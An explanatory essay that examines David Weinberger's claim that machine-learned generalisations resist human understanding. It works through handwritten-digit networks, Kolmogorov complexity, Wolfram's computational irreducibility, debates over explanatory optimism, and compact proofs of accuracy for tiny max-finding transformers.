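# Why machine-learning generalisations may resist human understanding and apply only by running the model

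## What a machine-learned generalisation is, and the claim about it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A person writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit the examples, rather than writing out the program's steps as in conventional programming. The adjusted numbers and the fixed arithmetic that uses them make up the model. A model that also gives good answers on inputs outside the examples has generalised, and whatever in it makes this possible is its learned generalisation, which nobody wrote down. In 2021 the writer David Weinberger argued that such generalisations are often beyond human understanding, that they depend on very specific configurations of data, and that people can usually apply them only by running the model, which means carrying out all its arithmetic on the input.

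### Handwritten digits, by rule and by example

The obvious way to program a computer to recognise a handwritten 8 is to describe the shape as a smaller circle on top of a larger one. This is a stated rule, which means a person can follow it and it can be written in words, as a formula or as a short program. It works on tidy digits, but the programmer has to add an exception when someone leaves the upper loop open or draws the two loops the same size. Michael Nielsen warns in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, that anyone who tries to make such rules precise soon ends up in "a morass of exceptions and caveats and special cases".

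Nielsen tests one very crude stated rule, which assigns a new image to the digit whose average darkness is closest to the image's own. The rule gets 22.25% of 10,000 images right, where guessing would get about 10%.

His alternative is a small neural network. Each neuron is a short calculation that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

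output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A neural network is many of these neurons arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer used as inputs to the next. In Nielsen's network, the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers that each give the darkness of one pixel. These feed a middle layer of 30 neurons, which feeds a final layer of ten, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest output. The network's parameters are its weights and biases. It has 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 weights and 40 biases, for a total of 23,860 parameters.

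Training adjusts those numbers, which start out random, without anyone telling the network about features such as circles. The program runs the network on ten labelled images and compares the outputs with the desired ones (for a 6, a 1 from the neuron that stands for 6 and a 0 from the other nine). It adds up the squared differences to measure the error. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, moves each parameter a step that way, and goes on to the next ten images.

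The images come from MNIST, a public collection of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Nielsen trained on 50,000 of them and kept 10,000 others, written by different people, for testing. Test accuracy, the share of these test images classified correctly, was 91.29% after one pass through the training images and peaked at 95.42% over 30 passes. The peak comes from the best of three runs, so it slightly overstates the method's usual accuracy, but it is still far above 22.25%.

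A high score on the training images alone would prove very little, because a network with 23,860 adjustable numbers can fit accidental features of those images. A model that does this at the expense of accuracy on new inputs is overfitted. A later chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* deliberately causes overfitting by training the same network on only 1,000 images. The teaching notes *Experiment 1* describe a run on a reduced training set in which the network eventually classified every training image correctly but never more than 82.27% of the test images.

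So the well-trained network has learned something about handwritten digits in general, but it is harder to say what. Nielsen suggests that the middle neurons might respond to fragments of a digit, such as the four arcs that together make a 0, but cautions that the network need not work this way. Training set the parameters automatically and produced no explanation of them.

Much larger models, such as the language models that chatbots run on, raise the same difficulty. A language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, which developers train on text to predict what comes next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's parameters and internal activity to try to work out what procedure it carries out.

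### Weinberger's claim

Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who moved into the technology field in the 1980s, argues in *Learn from machine learning*, an essay published by Aeon in November 2021, that machine-learning models do generalise, but that their generalisations lack the features for which people have prized the traditional kind. This is his answer to the obvious objection that machine learning can't do without generalisations, since developers make a model by generalising from data, and a model that failed to generalise would be overfitted and useless. He names three features of traditional generalisations and contrasts machine-learned ones with them on each.

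| What people like about traditional generalisations | How learned generalisations differ |
| --- | --- |
| People can understand them | They are not always understandable |
| They often allow deductive conclusions | They are statistical, probabilistic and mainly inductive |
| People can apply them to particular cases | People usually cannot apply them except by running the model |

A deductive conclusion must be true if its premises are. If all copper conducts electricity and this wire is copper, then this wire conducts electricity. The digit network's answers have no such guarantee. It produces ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the largest corresponds to the wrong digit for about one in every 22 test images.

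Weinberger adds that learned generalisations can be "oddly particular". For example, a pattern of veins in a retinal scan might be a sign of coming arthritis, but only if 50 other factors in the patient's health record have specific values, and those values can change with how the factors interact. The model uses this relationship to predict arthritis, but a doctor who tried to write it down would have to record which combinations of the 50 values count. Even if each factor could take only two values, there would be about a quadrillion combinations. He compares this to the clues in a murder mystery, which identify the killer only when taken together and are of no use in the next case.

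Both this example and the essay's other main illustration, a model of the human metabolism that he calls DeepMetab, are invented. Researchers have since built real classifiers that read unexpected facts from retinal images, and Weinberger (2025) himself turned to retinal scans that predict heart attacks. The 2021 essay describes what a learned generalisation could be like but does not check that description against a trained model.

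Weinberger has stated the claim with varying caution. In *Dust Rising*, a post on his blog, Joho the Blog, he summarised the essay as saying that learned generalisations often depend on "far more specific configurations of data" than traditional ones do, and "thus" often lie beyond human understanding. The "thus" makes the specificity the reason for the lack of understanding, but a pattern might be very specific and still easy to state, or cover a huge range of cases and be impossible to describe. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) drops the earlier "usually" and says flatly that people cannot apply machine learning's generalisations and have to use a model to do it. It also replaces the contrast about deduction with one about breadth, in which traditional generalisations cover many different cases, while learned ones may not hold beyond the model that embodies them. The hedged 2021 version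 is more defensible and is the one worth testing.

### A separate claim about the world

In the essay, Weinberger describes two ways of thinking about a model that works although nobody can explain it. The first accepts the lack of explanation in exchange for useful predictions. The second, which he prefers, is that models work because they take in more data, in finer detail, than a system could if people had to be able to understand it. If so, the models' success is evidence about reality, and "the world is the real black box".

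He illustrates this with a falling coin. Anyone who knows the laws of gravity and air resistance, the relevant masses and the height of the drop can calculate the time of fall well enough for most purposes. To calculate it exactly, they would also need to know which pigeons are about to disturb the air and how strongly distant stars pull on the coin. He holds that the laws are true but not sufficient for understanding what happens, because every particular affects every other. He thinks Western philosophy has been too quick to treat the unchanging laws as real and the many particulars as mere appearance.

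This is a philosophical claim, and the claim about models could be true without it. A model can be complicated for reasons unrelated to the world. Nielsen's network starts from random numbers, and he warns readers that a second training run will give somewhat different results. Two runs can be about equally accurate with quite different parameters, so a good part of the detail in either set comes from accidents of training rather than from handwriting itself. Conversely, the world may be as tangled as Weinberger thinks while a short law is still good enough for the purpose at hand, as he grants in the case of the coin. He concedes part of this in the 2023 article, where he says that a thing may be inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet, and that a model's complexity "sometimes" reflects the world's.

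Weinberger has pursued the theme for years. Clark (2017) quotes his article *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, in a piece of the same title, where Weinberger suggested that machines may come closer to the truth than people ever could. *The Rise of Particulars* (2024) compares machine learning with ethics, where general principles have had similar prestige, and a new book, *Beautiful Particulars*, is due in November 2026. Stephen Downes (2021) thought the Aeon essay would become "an emerging (and transformational) consensus", but Weinberger reports on his blog that about a dozen people read drafts and none of them agreed with it entirely.

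### Three meanings of "only by running the model"

The claim that people can apply a learned generalisation only by running the model can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim may mean that no person could do the arithmetic. A person could just about do it for Nielsen's digit network, which requires 23,820 multiplications per image. At ten seconds for each multiplication and the addition that goes with it, the work would take about 66 hours, or less if the person skipped the white pixels, which have the value 0. A model with a billion parameters, each used once, would take the same person more than 300 years. Weinberger often seems to have this meaning in mind. *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, an excerpt from his 2019 book *Everyday Chaos*, discusses Deep Patient, a system that predicts illnesses, and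 says that a doctor who wanted to understand one of its predictions would have to internalise millions of data points with all their connections and weightings. Machine learning is not unique in requiring such long calculations. Weather forecasters have long used programs that apply known equations of physics, and no person could do that arithmetic either.

A stronger reading is that there is no shortcut, meaning no way to learn a model's output for a given input, or a general fact about its outputs, with less computation than running it. Nielsen gives the example of a single neuron that decides whether to go to a cheese festival. It has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the weather is good, whether a partner will come, and whether the festival is near public transport. The weights are 6, 2 and 2, and the neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum is greater than 5. The second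 and third inputs add at most 4 together, so they never change the output, and a person who notices this can skip the sum and check the weather. If the threshold is lowered to 3, the rule gets longer (go if the weather is good, or if both of the other answers are yes), but a person can still state and use it. Although finding a shortcut is enough to prove that one exists, failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none, because that is a claim about every possible computation. Whether a short description of a model must exist even when nobody has found it is a separate question.

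The phrase can also mean that nobody can learn a general fact about the model as a whole, such as its accuracy, except by sampling its outputs. Nielsen got his 95.42% by running the network on 10,000 images and counting the correct answers, rather than by deriving it from the 23,860 parameters. Nobody could test every possible input instead, because even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 images (roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros), nearly all of them meaningless specks with no correct label. The festival neuron's overall behaviour, by contrast, can be worked out from its weights and threshold. If the weather is good on 60% of weekends, then with the threshold at 5 it will output 1 on 60% of weekends.

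These meanings are independent. A neuron might add up a thousand inputs, each the result of throwing a die. Finding the exact total for a particular throw requires reading every die, but anyone can work out that the average total is 3,500 without throwing any. Conversely, training might produce an enormous network that only applies the festival rule. No human could follow its arithmetic, though looking at the weather would give the same answer.

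### What to ask of a particular model

Weinberger says "often" and "usually", so a single example can neither refute his claim nor prove it. Testing it means examining a range of actual models, from networks with ten parameters to language models, medical classifiers and chess programs. Applying the claim to any one of these models involves three questions.

To fully state the pattern a model has learned, someone would have to give a rule in words, a formula or a short program that matches the model on new inputs. A partial statement could be a rule that covers most cases, or several overlapping rules that each help with some. Researchers can measure how much of the model's accuracy the stated version keeps.

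Weinberger's phrase about "specific configurations of data" conflates dependence on the input with dependence on the training data. The retinal example is about the input, because the pattern holds only if many features of one patient's record occur in a particular combination. A model may also depend closely on which examples its developers happened to train it on, as the overfitted digit network did, so that other examples of the same kind would have led to a different generalisation.

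Whether anyone can use the pattern without the model may depend on which of the three meanings of "only by running" is intended. A person might apply the rule by hand, a program that needs less computation might reproduce the output, or a researcher might deduce the model's accuracy from its parameters but still have to run it to get any single answer.

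## Arguments over whether a short description must exist

Nobody has written a short rule that does what Nielsen's digit network does, but one may still exist. Several writers have tried to settle the question in general, without analysing any particular network. Some argue that a model that does a hard task well must be too complicated to describe briefly. Others reply that a model could not generalise unless it had picked up some regularity, which people can hope to state.

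### Rules for tic-tac-toe and rules for Go

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, or about 10^1600 if one counts only games of 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each move. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position at a glance. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rules matter most, but a great many others together still hold much of the information about how to play better. Writers of instruction books have long tried to distil the game, largely without success.

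The huge number of possible games of Go does not by itself show that Go has no short rules for winning. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With large heaps the number of possible games is astronomical, but a player can win from every winnable position by following a short rule about the heap sizes written in binary. The better evidence about Go is that people have looked for short rules for a very long time without finding any, which makes such rules unlikely but does not rule them out.

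Lillicrap and Kording also give a more general reason to expect long descriptions. Most of the information in a working model comes from the world, and they think much of the world does not compress. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general law implies these facts, so a person or a model has to learn each one separately, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. Lillicrap and Kording expect short models to work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps a person's eyes steady while the head turns.

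Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink trained networks. Researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. That is far fewer than the millions such networks usually have, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand the shrunken versions either.

They recommend trying to understand how a network is set up and trained instead of the trained network itself. A program that learns to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines of code. The code specifies how the neurons connect, how to measure error and how to adjust the parameters, and an engineer who understands these things can build variants for other tasks. They think neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

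Knowing the recipe is a real kind of understanding, but it does not explain why a network calls a particular image a cat. The recipe is also short only if it leaves out the training data. Nielsen's 50,000 training images take up about 39 million bytes at one byte per pixel, and his network's 23,860 parameters take up less than 100,000 bytes at four bytes each. With the images included, the recipe is about 400 times as long as the network it produces. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could take in the data as a whole, and that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks or prove that none is possible.

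### The shortest program

Mathematicians measure how short a description of a function f can be by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x.

K(f) = the smallest |p| such that program p outputs f(x) for every x

Suppose a model takes the answers to 20 yes/no questions and outputs yes or no. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of answers, so a complete table of the model's outputs takes 1,048,576 bits. If the model simply repeats the answer to the first question, a one-line program can replace the table. If someone filled in the table by tossing a coin for each entry, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in 2^99 can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the table.

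Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A more serious limitation is that no procedure can compute K(f) for every function, so a failed search for a short program is only weak evidence that none exists.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove what he calls the complexity gap theorem. Let f be the model and g a proposed explanation, which is also a function from inputs to outputs. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, g and f differ on at least one input. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

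The theorem is correct, but it comes close to restating the definition. The comparison is with the shortest program that does what the model does, which may be far shorter than the list of parameters. An enormous network that only applied the cheese-festival rule, for example, would have a tiny K(f). The theorem does not address what people want to know, which is whether real networks have programs much shorter than their parameter lists.

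The gap theorem also guarantees only one differing input. Suppose the model with 20 questions follows a short rule on every combination of answers except one. Specifying the exception takes about 20 bits, so a rule that omits it is simpler than the model and wrong on one combination in 1,048,576. Rao distinguishes an explanation's expected error, its average disagreement with the model over the inputs that occur in practice, from its worst-case error, its largest disagreement on any input. The theorem forces the worst-case error above zero but allows the expected error to be negligible. That would not satisfy an engineer whose system must never fail, but most people who want to understand a model don't need an explanation that matches it on every input.

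Some differences between an explanation's answers and the network's do no harm. Nielsen's network gives answers for countless speckled images that show no digit, and an explanation loses nothing of value by giving different answers for them. When the network misreads a real digit, an explanation that gives a different answer may be right.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) quantifies such differences with a measure based on the minimum description length principle, which adds the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it. An explanation is worth having when both it and its corrections are short. The rule with one exception needs about 20 bits of corrections, while any short rule for the coin-toss table would need corrections about as long as the table.

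Rao's stronger theorem, about random functions like the coin-toss table, states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right, because a program could list 90% of the table, answer "no" for the rest, and be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. His proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is still a strong result.

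The counting argument about most possible functions does not apply to a trained model that generalises, because a model cannot generalise from examples that have no pattern. If coin tosses had produced the table, seeing half of it would not help you guess the other half. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this point by defining structure as compressibility. An idealised pendulum has structure because one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of its positions. They note that models trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. A network that reads 95% of unfamiliar digits correctly must therefore have picked up some structure.

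That still does not settle how short its description could be. The fact that an ImageNet network can be shrunk to 100,000 parameters is evidence of a great deal of structure, but that is still far more parameters than anyone can read.

Rao's results on smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, raise a similar difficulty. He divides the input space into a grid and records one output for each cell in a table that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels and two divisions for each, the grid would have 2^784 cells. But Nielsen's 23,860 parameters already describe his network completely, so the number of cells reflects the inefficiency of the grid and we can learn little about the network from it.

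### Short rules that take a long time to run

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program takes to run. A program could play Go perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end and choosing a move that guarantees the best result. It would fit on a page, but no computer could ever finish the calculation. Perfect play at Go therefore has a short description in the mathematical sense. The description Lillicrap and Kording found missing is one that is both short and quick to use.

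Two programs of similar length can also take very different numbers of steps. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, sets out two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, swapping them when necessary. The other uses the remainder after division. To find that the greatest common divisor of 1,000,000 and 3 is 1, the first program needs 333,336 subtractions, while the second needs two remainders, each quick to work out by long division.

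The length of a description and the work needed to use it can vary independently:

| | Little work per answer | Much work per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | Three rules for tic-tac-toe | Perfect Go by trying every continuation |
| Long description | A telephone directory | A large network, if it has no shorter equivalent |

A telephone directory is hard to shorten because it has almost no pattern, but finding a number in it takes seconds. Similarly, someone could store a small network's output for every possible input and look up answers instead of running it, but the stored outputs wouldn't help anyone understand the network.

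The laws of physics often belong in the top right of the table. Under Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For two bodies alone in space, this leads to formulas for their positions on any date. No comparable formula exists for three bodies in general, so astronomers compute the pulls, move each body a very small step, and repeat. The law is short and well understood, but applying it to three bodies generally means running a program. Weinberger therefore draws too sharp a contrast between traditional generalisations, which people can apply themselves, and learned ones, which they need the model to apply.

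Unlike an unexplained network, the law still lets astronomers conclude, without any simulation, that the total energy of the three bodies stays constant.

### Wolfram's irreducible computations

The scientist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks that many processes have no shortcut, and calls them computationally irreducible. His favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of coloured cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

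Some of these automata are easy to predict. Suppose a cell is black at the next step whenever it or either neighbour is black now. If the row starts with one black cell, the black stretch grows by one cell at each end with every step. We can therefore calculate, without running the automaton, that the stretch will be 2,000,001 cells long after a million steps.

Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* describes a less predictable automaton with three colours. A cell and its two neighbours can have 27 combinations of colours, so the rule is a list of 27 outcomes, which takes only 43 bits to write down. If the row starts with a single coloured cell, a complicated pattern spreads out, lasts for exactly 40 steps and then dies out, leaving every cell white. The number 40 does not appear in the list, and the straightforward way to find it is to run the automaton and count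 the steps.

Wolfram found this rule by random search. His program started with a rule that did nothing, changed one of the 27 outcomes at random, and discarded the change if it moved the pattern's lifetime further from 40. It repeated this until the lifetime reached 40. Other sequences of random changes led to other rules with the same lifetime, and he could find no clear mechanism in any of them.

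He regards this as a minimal version of machine learning. He thinks training searches through a vast stock of complicated computations until it finds one that does the job. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying about, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He concludes that there is a trade-off, because a model people can understand must be computationally reducible, and such a model cannot use the full power of computation. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility, which are limited regularities inside an irreducible process, such as the laws that describe a gas even though nobody can follow its molecules. But he doubts that the pockets in a trained model will always be ones people care about.

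The experiments support part of this by showing that a blind search can find a rule that works for no reason a person can see. But Wolfram infers, rather than proves, that the rules he found are irreducible, based on how complicated the patterns look and on his wider experience of such systems.

Another of his experiments counts against the trade-off. He used a grid in which each position could follow either of two rules, and searched at random for an arrangement whose pattern would last exactly 50 steps. A person can build a simple solution by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the search normally missed that solution and found a complicated one. The complexity came from the way the program searched, since an understandable arrangement would have worked just as well.

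It is also unclear how far the argument carries over to ordinary networks. An automaton can run for any number of steps, and irreducibility matters most when that number is large. Nielsen's network does the same fixed set of multiplications for every image, so the practical question is how many of them someone could skip. Researchers have measured this for some very small networks.

Irreducibility differs from incompressibility, as Wolfram's automaton shows. Its rule fits in 43 bits, but there may be no quicker way to find out what it does than to run it. People sometimes mistakenly treat the two terms as synonyms, as the blogger Malcolm Pollack does in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*.

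### Opacity, and whether it is where the value lies

In 2009 the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

Whether Nielsen's network is opaque by this definition depends on which elements are relevant. If they are the multiplications, a patient person could go through all of them. If they include what each middle neuron has come to respond to, the network is opaque even to Nielsen. The definition's reference to a time also matters, because ordinary opacity can end when somebody finds an explanation, whereas essential opacity is permanent but much harder to establish.

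The definition places the difficulty in the relation between a process and a person. But Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in computer simulation and machine learning does not come from any limitation of the people involved. Opacity also occurs outside computers. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog by academics, gives the example of brain processes whose inputs and outputs people can track, but not what happens in between. It adds that thinkers once used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms in nature and the mind when they could see only the start and the end.

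Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University goes much further and claims that the opaque part of a language model is the valuable part. The argument of Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, is a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of rules that people can read and that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
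3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s, for which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the set of rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

The fourth step fails. The expert systems people wrote were weaker than language models, but step 3 uses "expert system" for any possible set of readable rules, including sets nobody has written. If a readable set of rules matched a language model on every input, it would be an expert system exactly as capable as that model. Ruling out such a system in advance assumes the conclusion.

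Even if the proof worked, it would show only that readable rules leave something out, not that what they cover is worthless.

Cheng's second argument explains why one might expect the rules to fail. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the knife depends on the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade, the force of the cut and much else, and each of these affects the others. Cheng holds that if-then rules treat cases separately and so can never capture variables that depend on one another continuously. This is close to Weinberger's example of the retinal scan.

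The trouble with this argument is that people do have short descriptions of things that continuously affect one another. Newton's law describes three gravitating bodies in one line, even though each one's path depends at every moment on the positions of the other two. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the tools that fall short, but a formula can relate continuous quantities without listing cases. Cheng is also inconsistent about how strong the claim is. At one point Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the butcher's skill and says only that writing it is impossible in practice, but later says that writing such knowledge down is impossible in principle.

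It remains a reasonable conjecture that learned models are most useful for the skills people could not write down in the 1980s. Cheng also thinks that local, approximate explanations of models are worth having because they can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

### The case for expecting explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite expectation the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply to systems that contain implicit explanations within some "explanatory complexity class", a term the paper leaves for later work to define. Both assume that people have whatever time, memory aids and tools they need.

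The principle would be false if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which models use in their calculations but nobody can translate into human terms. A concept that people merely lack today would not count as alien, since they might learn it with effort or from a good explanation. The paper offers the principle as a conjecture and does not argue that it is true. It claims that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves it.

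The paper offers an analogy with universal computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps one general intelligence can likewise understand any other of the same class. But the analogy may not be enough to support the principle. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can simulate a neural network by doing its arithmetic, and would still know no more about why it worked.

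Shortening a description does not necessarily make it easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but no easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues also warn that a concise description may be hard for a person to interpret, and that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which people do not have. Gauderis and colleagues use the weak principle to motivate their search for compact descriptions, but their formal results do not depend on it.

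Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mainly about what kind of regularity a trained model contains. A few lines may replace a great many parameters if the regularity is like the pendulum's. But if it is more like what people know about balloons, there may be far too many facts to learn, even though each is easy to state. The answer could well differ between tasks, and a single network could contain both kinds.

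The philosopher of science Mel Andrews questions a different assumption in this debate, that machine learning is very different from earlier statistics. In a 2023 paper that Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote, Andrews describes machine learning as an effort to automate inductive inference, which means drawing conclusions about new cases from evidence. Statisticians were doing that long before neural networks became popular. A single neuron in Nielsen's network uses the same formula as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating, for example, a patient's chance of illness from age and blood pressure. Andrews also criticises the "theory-free ideal", the hope that enough data will make theory unnecessary. Somebody always chooses what to measure and what form of model to fit, as Nielsen did when he chose to use 30 middle neurons.

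If Andrews is right, learning from data does not by itself make a generalisation hard to state. A logistic regression with three inputs learns its weights from data, and a reader can understand them quickly. If the same formula had ten thousand inputs that overlap in meaning, hardly anyone could summarise what the weights mean. This weakens the idea of a sharp break between traditional and learned generalisations, though Weinberger could reply that size makes the difference.

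## Finding the largest number: explaining tiny networks more cheaply than running them

It is easiest to measure how much of a network's arithmetic someone can skip when the network is tiny and does a job people already understand. Researchers have trained such networks to find the largest or second-largest number in a short list. Anyone can do this without a network, so stating the rule teaches nobody anything. It is harder to explain how the parameters carry out the rule, and to do so well enough to work out the network's accuracy with less computation than running it many times and counting the correct answers.

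### Picking the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each one takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They share the same design, with 8,320 parameters each, but each was trained from a different random start. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and on average the networks answer 99.92% of them correctly.

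The central step in a transformer is called attention. The network gives each of the four inputs a score, s, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

share of input i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

Each input also raises the totals of some of the 64 possible answers and lowers the totals of others. The network multiplies each input's effect by its share, adds up the results, and outputs the answer with the highest total. The last input also affects the totals without going through attention, but this turned out to matter very little.

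Gross and colleagues calculated the scores and effects by multiplying the relevant parameters together. A number's score depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing the number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its score, which makes its share about 3.4 times as large relative to the others. Each number mainly raises the total for that same number. So the network attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to.

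Given the inputs 10, 25, 40 and 41, the network gives about 77% of its attention to the 41 and nearly all the rest to the 40, and it outputs 41. The inputs 40, 40, 40 and 41 are harder because the attention on the three 40s adds up to about 47%, leaving 53% for the 41. The network is still right if it copies both numbers equally strongly. If each step up in size had multiplied the share of attention by less than 3, the three 40s would have outweighed the 41.

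The explanation doesn't match the networks exactly. They don't copy numbers below about 7 reliably, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the inputs also slightly affects the scores, and when Gross and colleagues removed this effect, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

All 151 networks learned this method. For a task this simple, the random start seems to affect only the details, such as how steeply attention rises with size.

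### Turning the explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues test their explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They call a proof compact if it needs little computation.

The simplest proof is a brute-force check, which runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It takes about 2^47 operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy, but it neither requires nor provides any understanding of the network. Every extra number in the list multiplies the possible inputs by 64, so Gross and colleagues chose lists of four, the longest they could feasibly check by brute force.

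The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the inputs are 12, 30, 50 and 20. The 12 and the 30 both draw a little attention away from the 50. Their joint effect is an average of their separate effects, so together they can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do in both places. If the network gives the right answer for 12, 12, 50, 20 and for 30, 30, 50, 20, along with a few other lists made from the same numbers, it must also give the right answer for the original list. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other.

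The number of such combinations grows with the cube of 64, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2^25 operations (34 million), roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. Gross and colleagues count a list as an error whenever the proof fails to establish that the network is right about it, so the networks do not really get the other 4.69% wrong.

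A proof that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of three numbers. According to the explanation of the network, a number far below the largest gets very little attention, so the proof groups all such numbers together and assumes that each could disrupt the output as much as the worst one. The best reported proof of this kind takes about 2 million (2^21) operations and guarantees at least 70.2% accuracy.

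Much of the loss comes from handling parts of the calculation separately. Suppose one part adds 10 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. But adding the lowest value of each part guarantees only a total of at least 0, because the two lowest values occur for different numbers. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before finding the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee is only half as high.

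| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Brute force leaves 64 totals for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, the ones that needed less computation tended to leave fewer numbers to measure. The researchers take this as evidence that a compact proof both requires and provides understanding.

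The sub-cubic proof still leaves about 2^13 = 8,192 numbers unexplained, nearly as many as the network has parameters. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a short description of what the network does, but a guarantee about a particular network also requires thousands of details that the description leaves out. One such detail is how the network copies 64 different numbers when it represents each with only 32 values. Gross and colleagues did not work this out and could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with it.

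### Why small errors ruin short proofs

The attention scores show why the guarantees fall so fast. The network's scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64-by-64 table, the product of four smaller tables of parameters. One pattern, in which the score rises with size, accounts for almost all of the large table. By a standard measure, it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so replacing the table with it causes only a small error.

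Multiplying the four smaller tables together takes computation, so a shorter proof would simplify each table first. Each simplification leaves a small error with no identifiable pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In the real network these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but a proof must cover every case it hasn't ruled out, including the one where they all push in the same harmful direction. The error in the scores in that case would be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gives no useful guarantee.

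If 10,000 small errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total will usually be within 200 of zero, but it could be as far away as 10,000. One of the sub-cubic proofs used a standard worst-case limit on this kind of error, and so guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003% for networks that are right 99.9% of the time.

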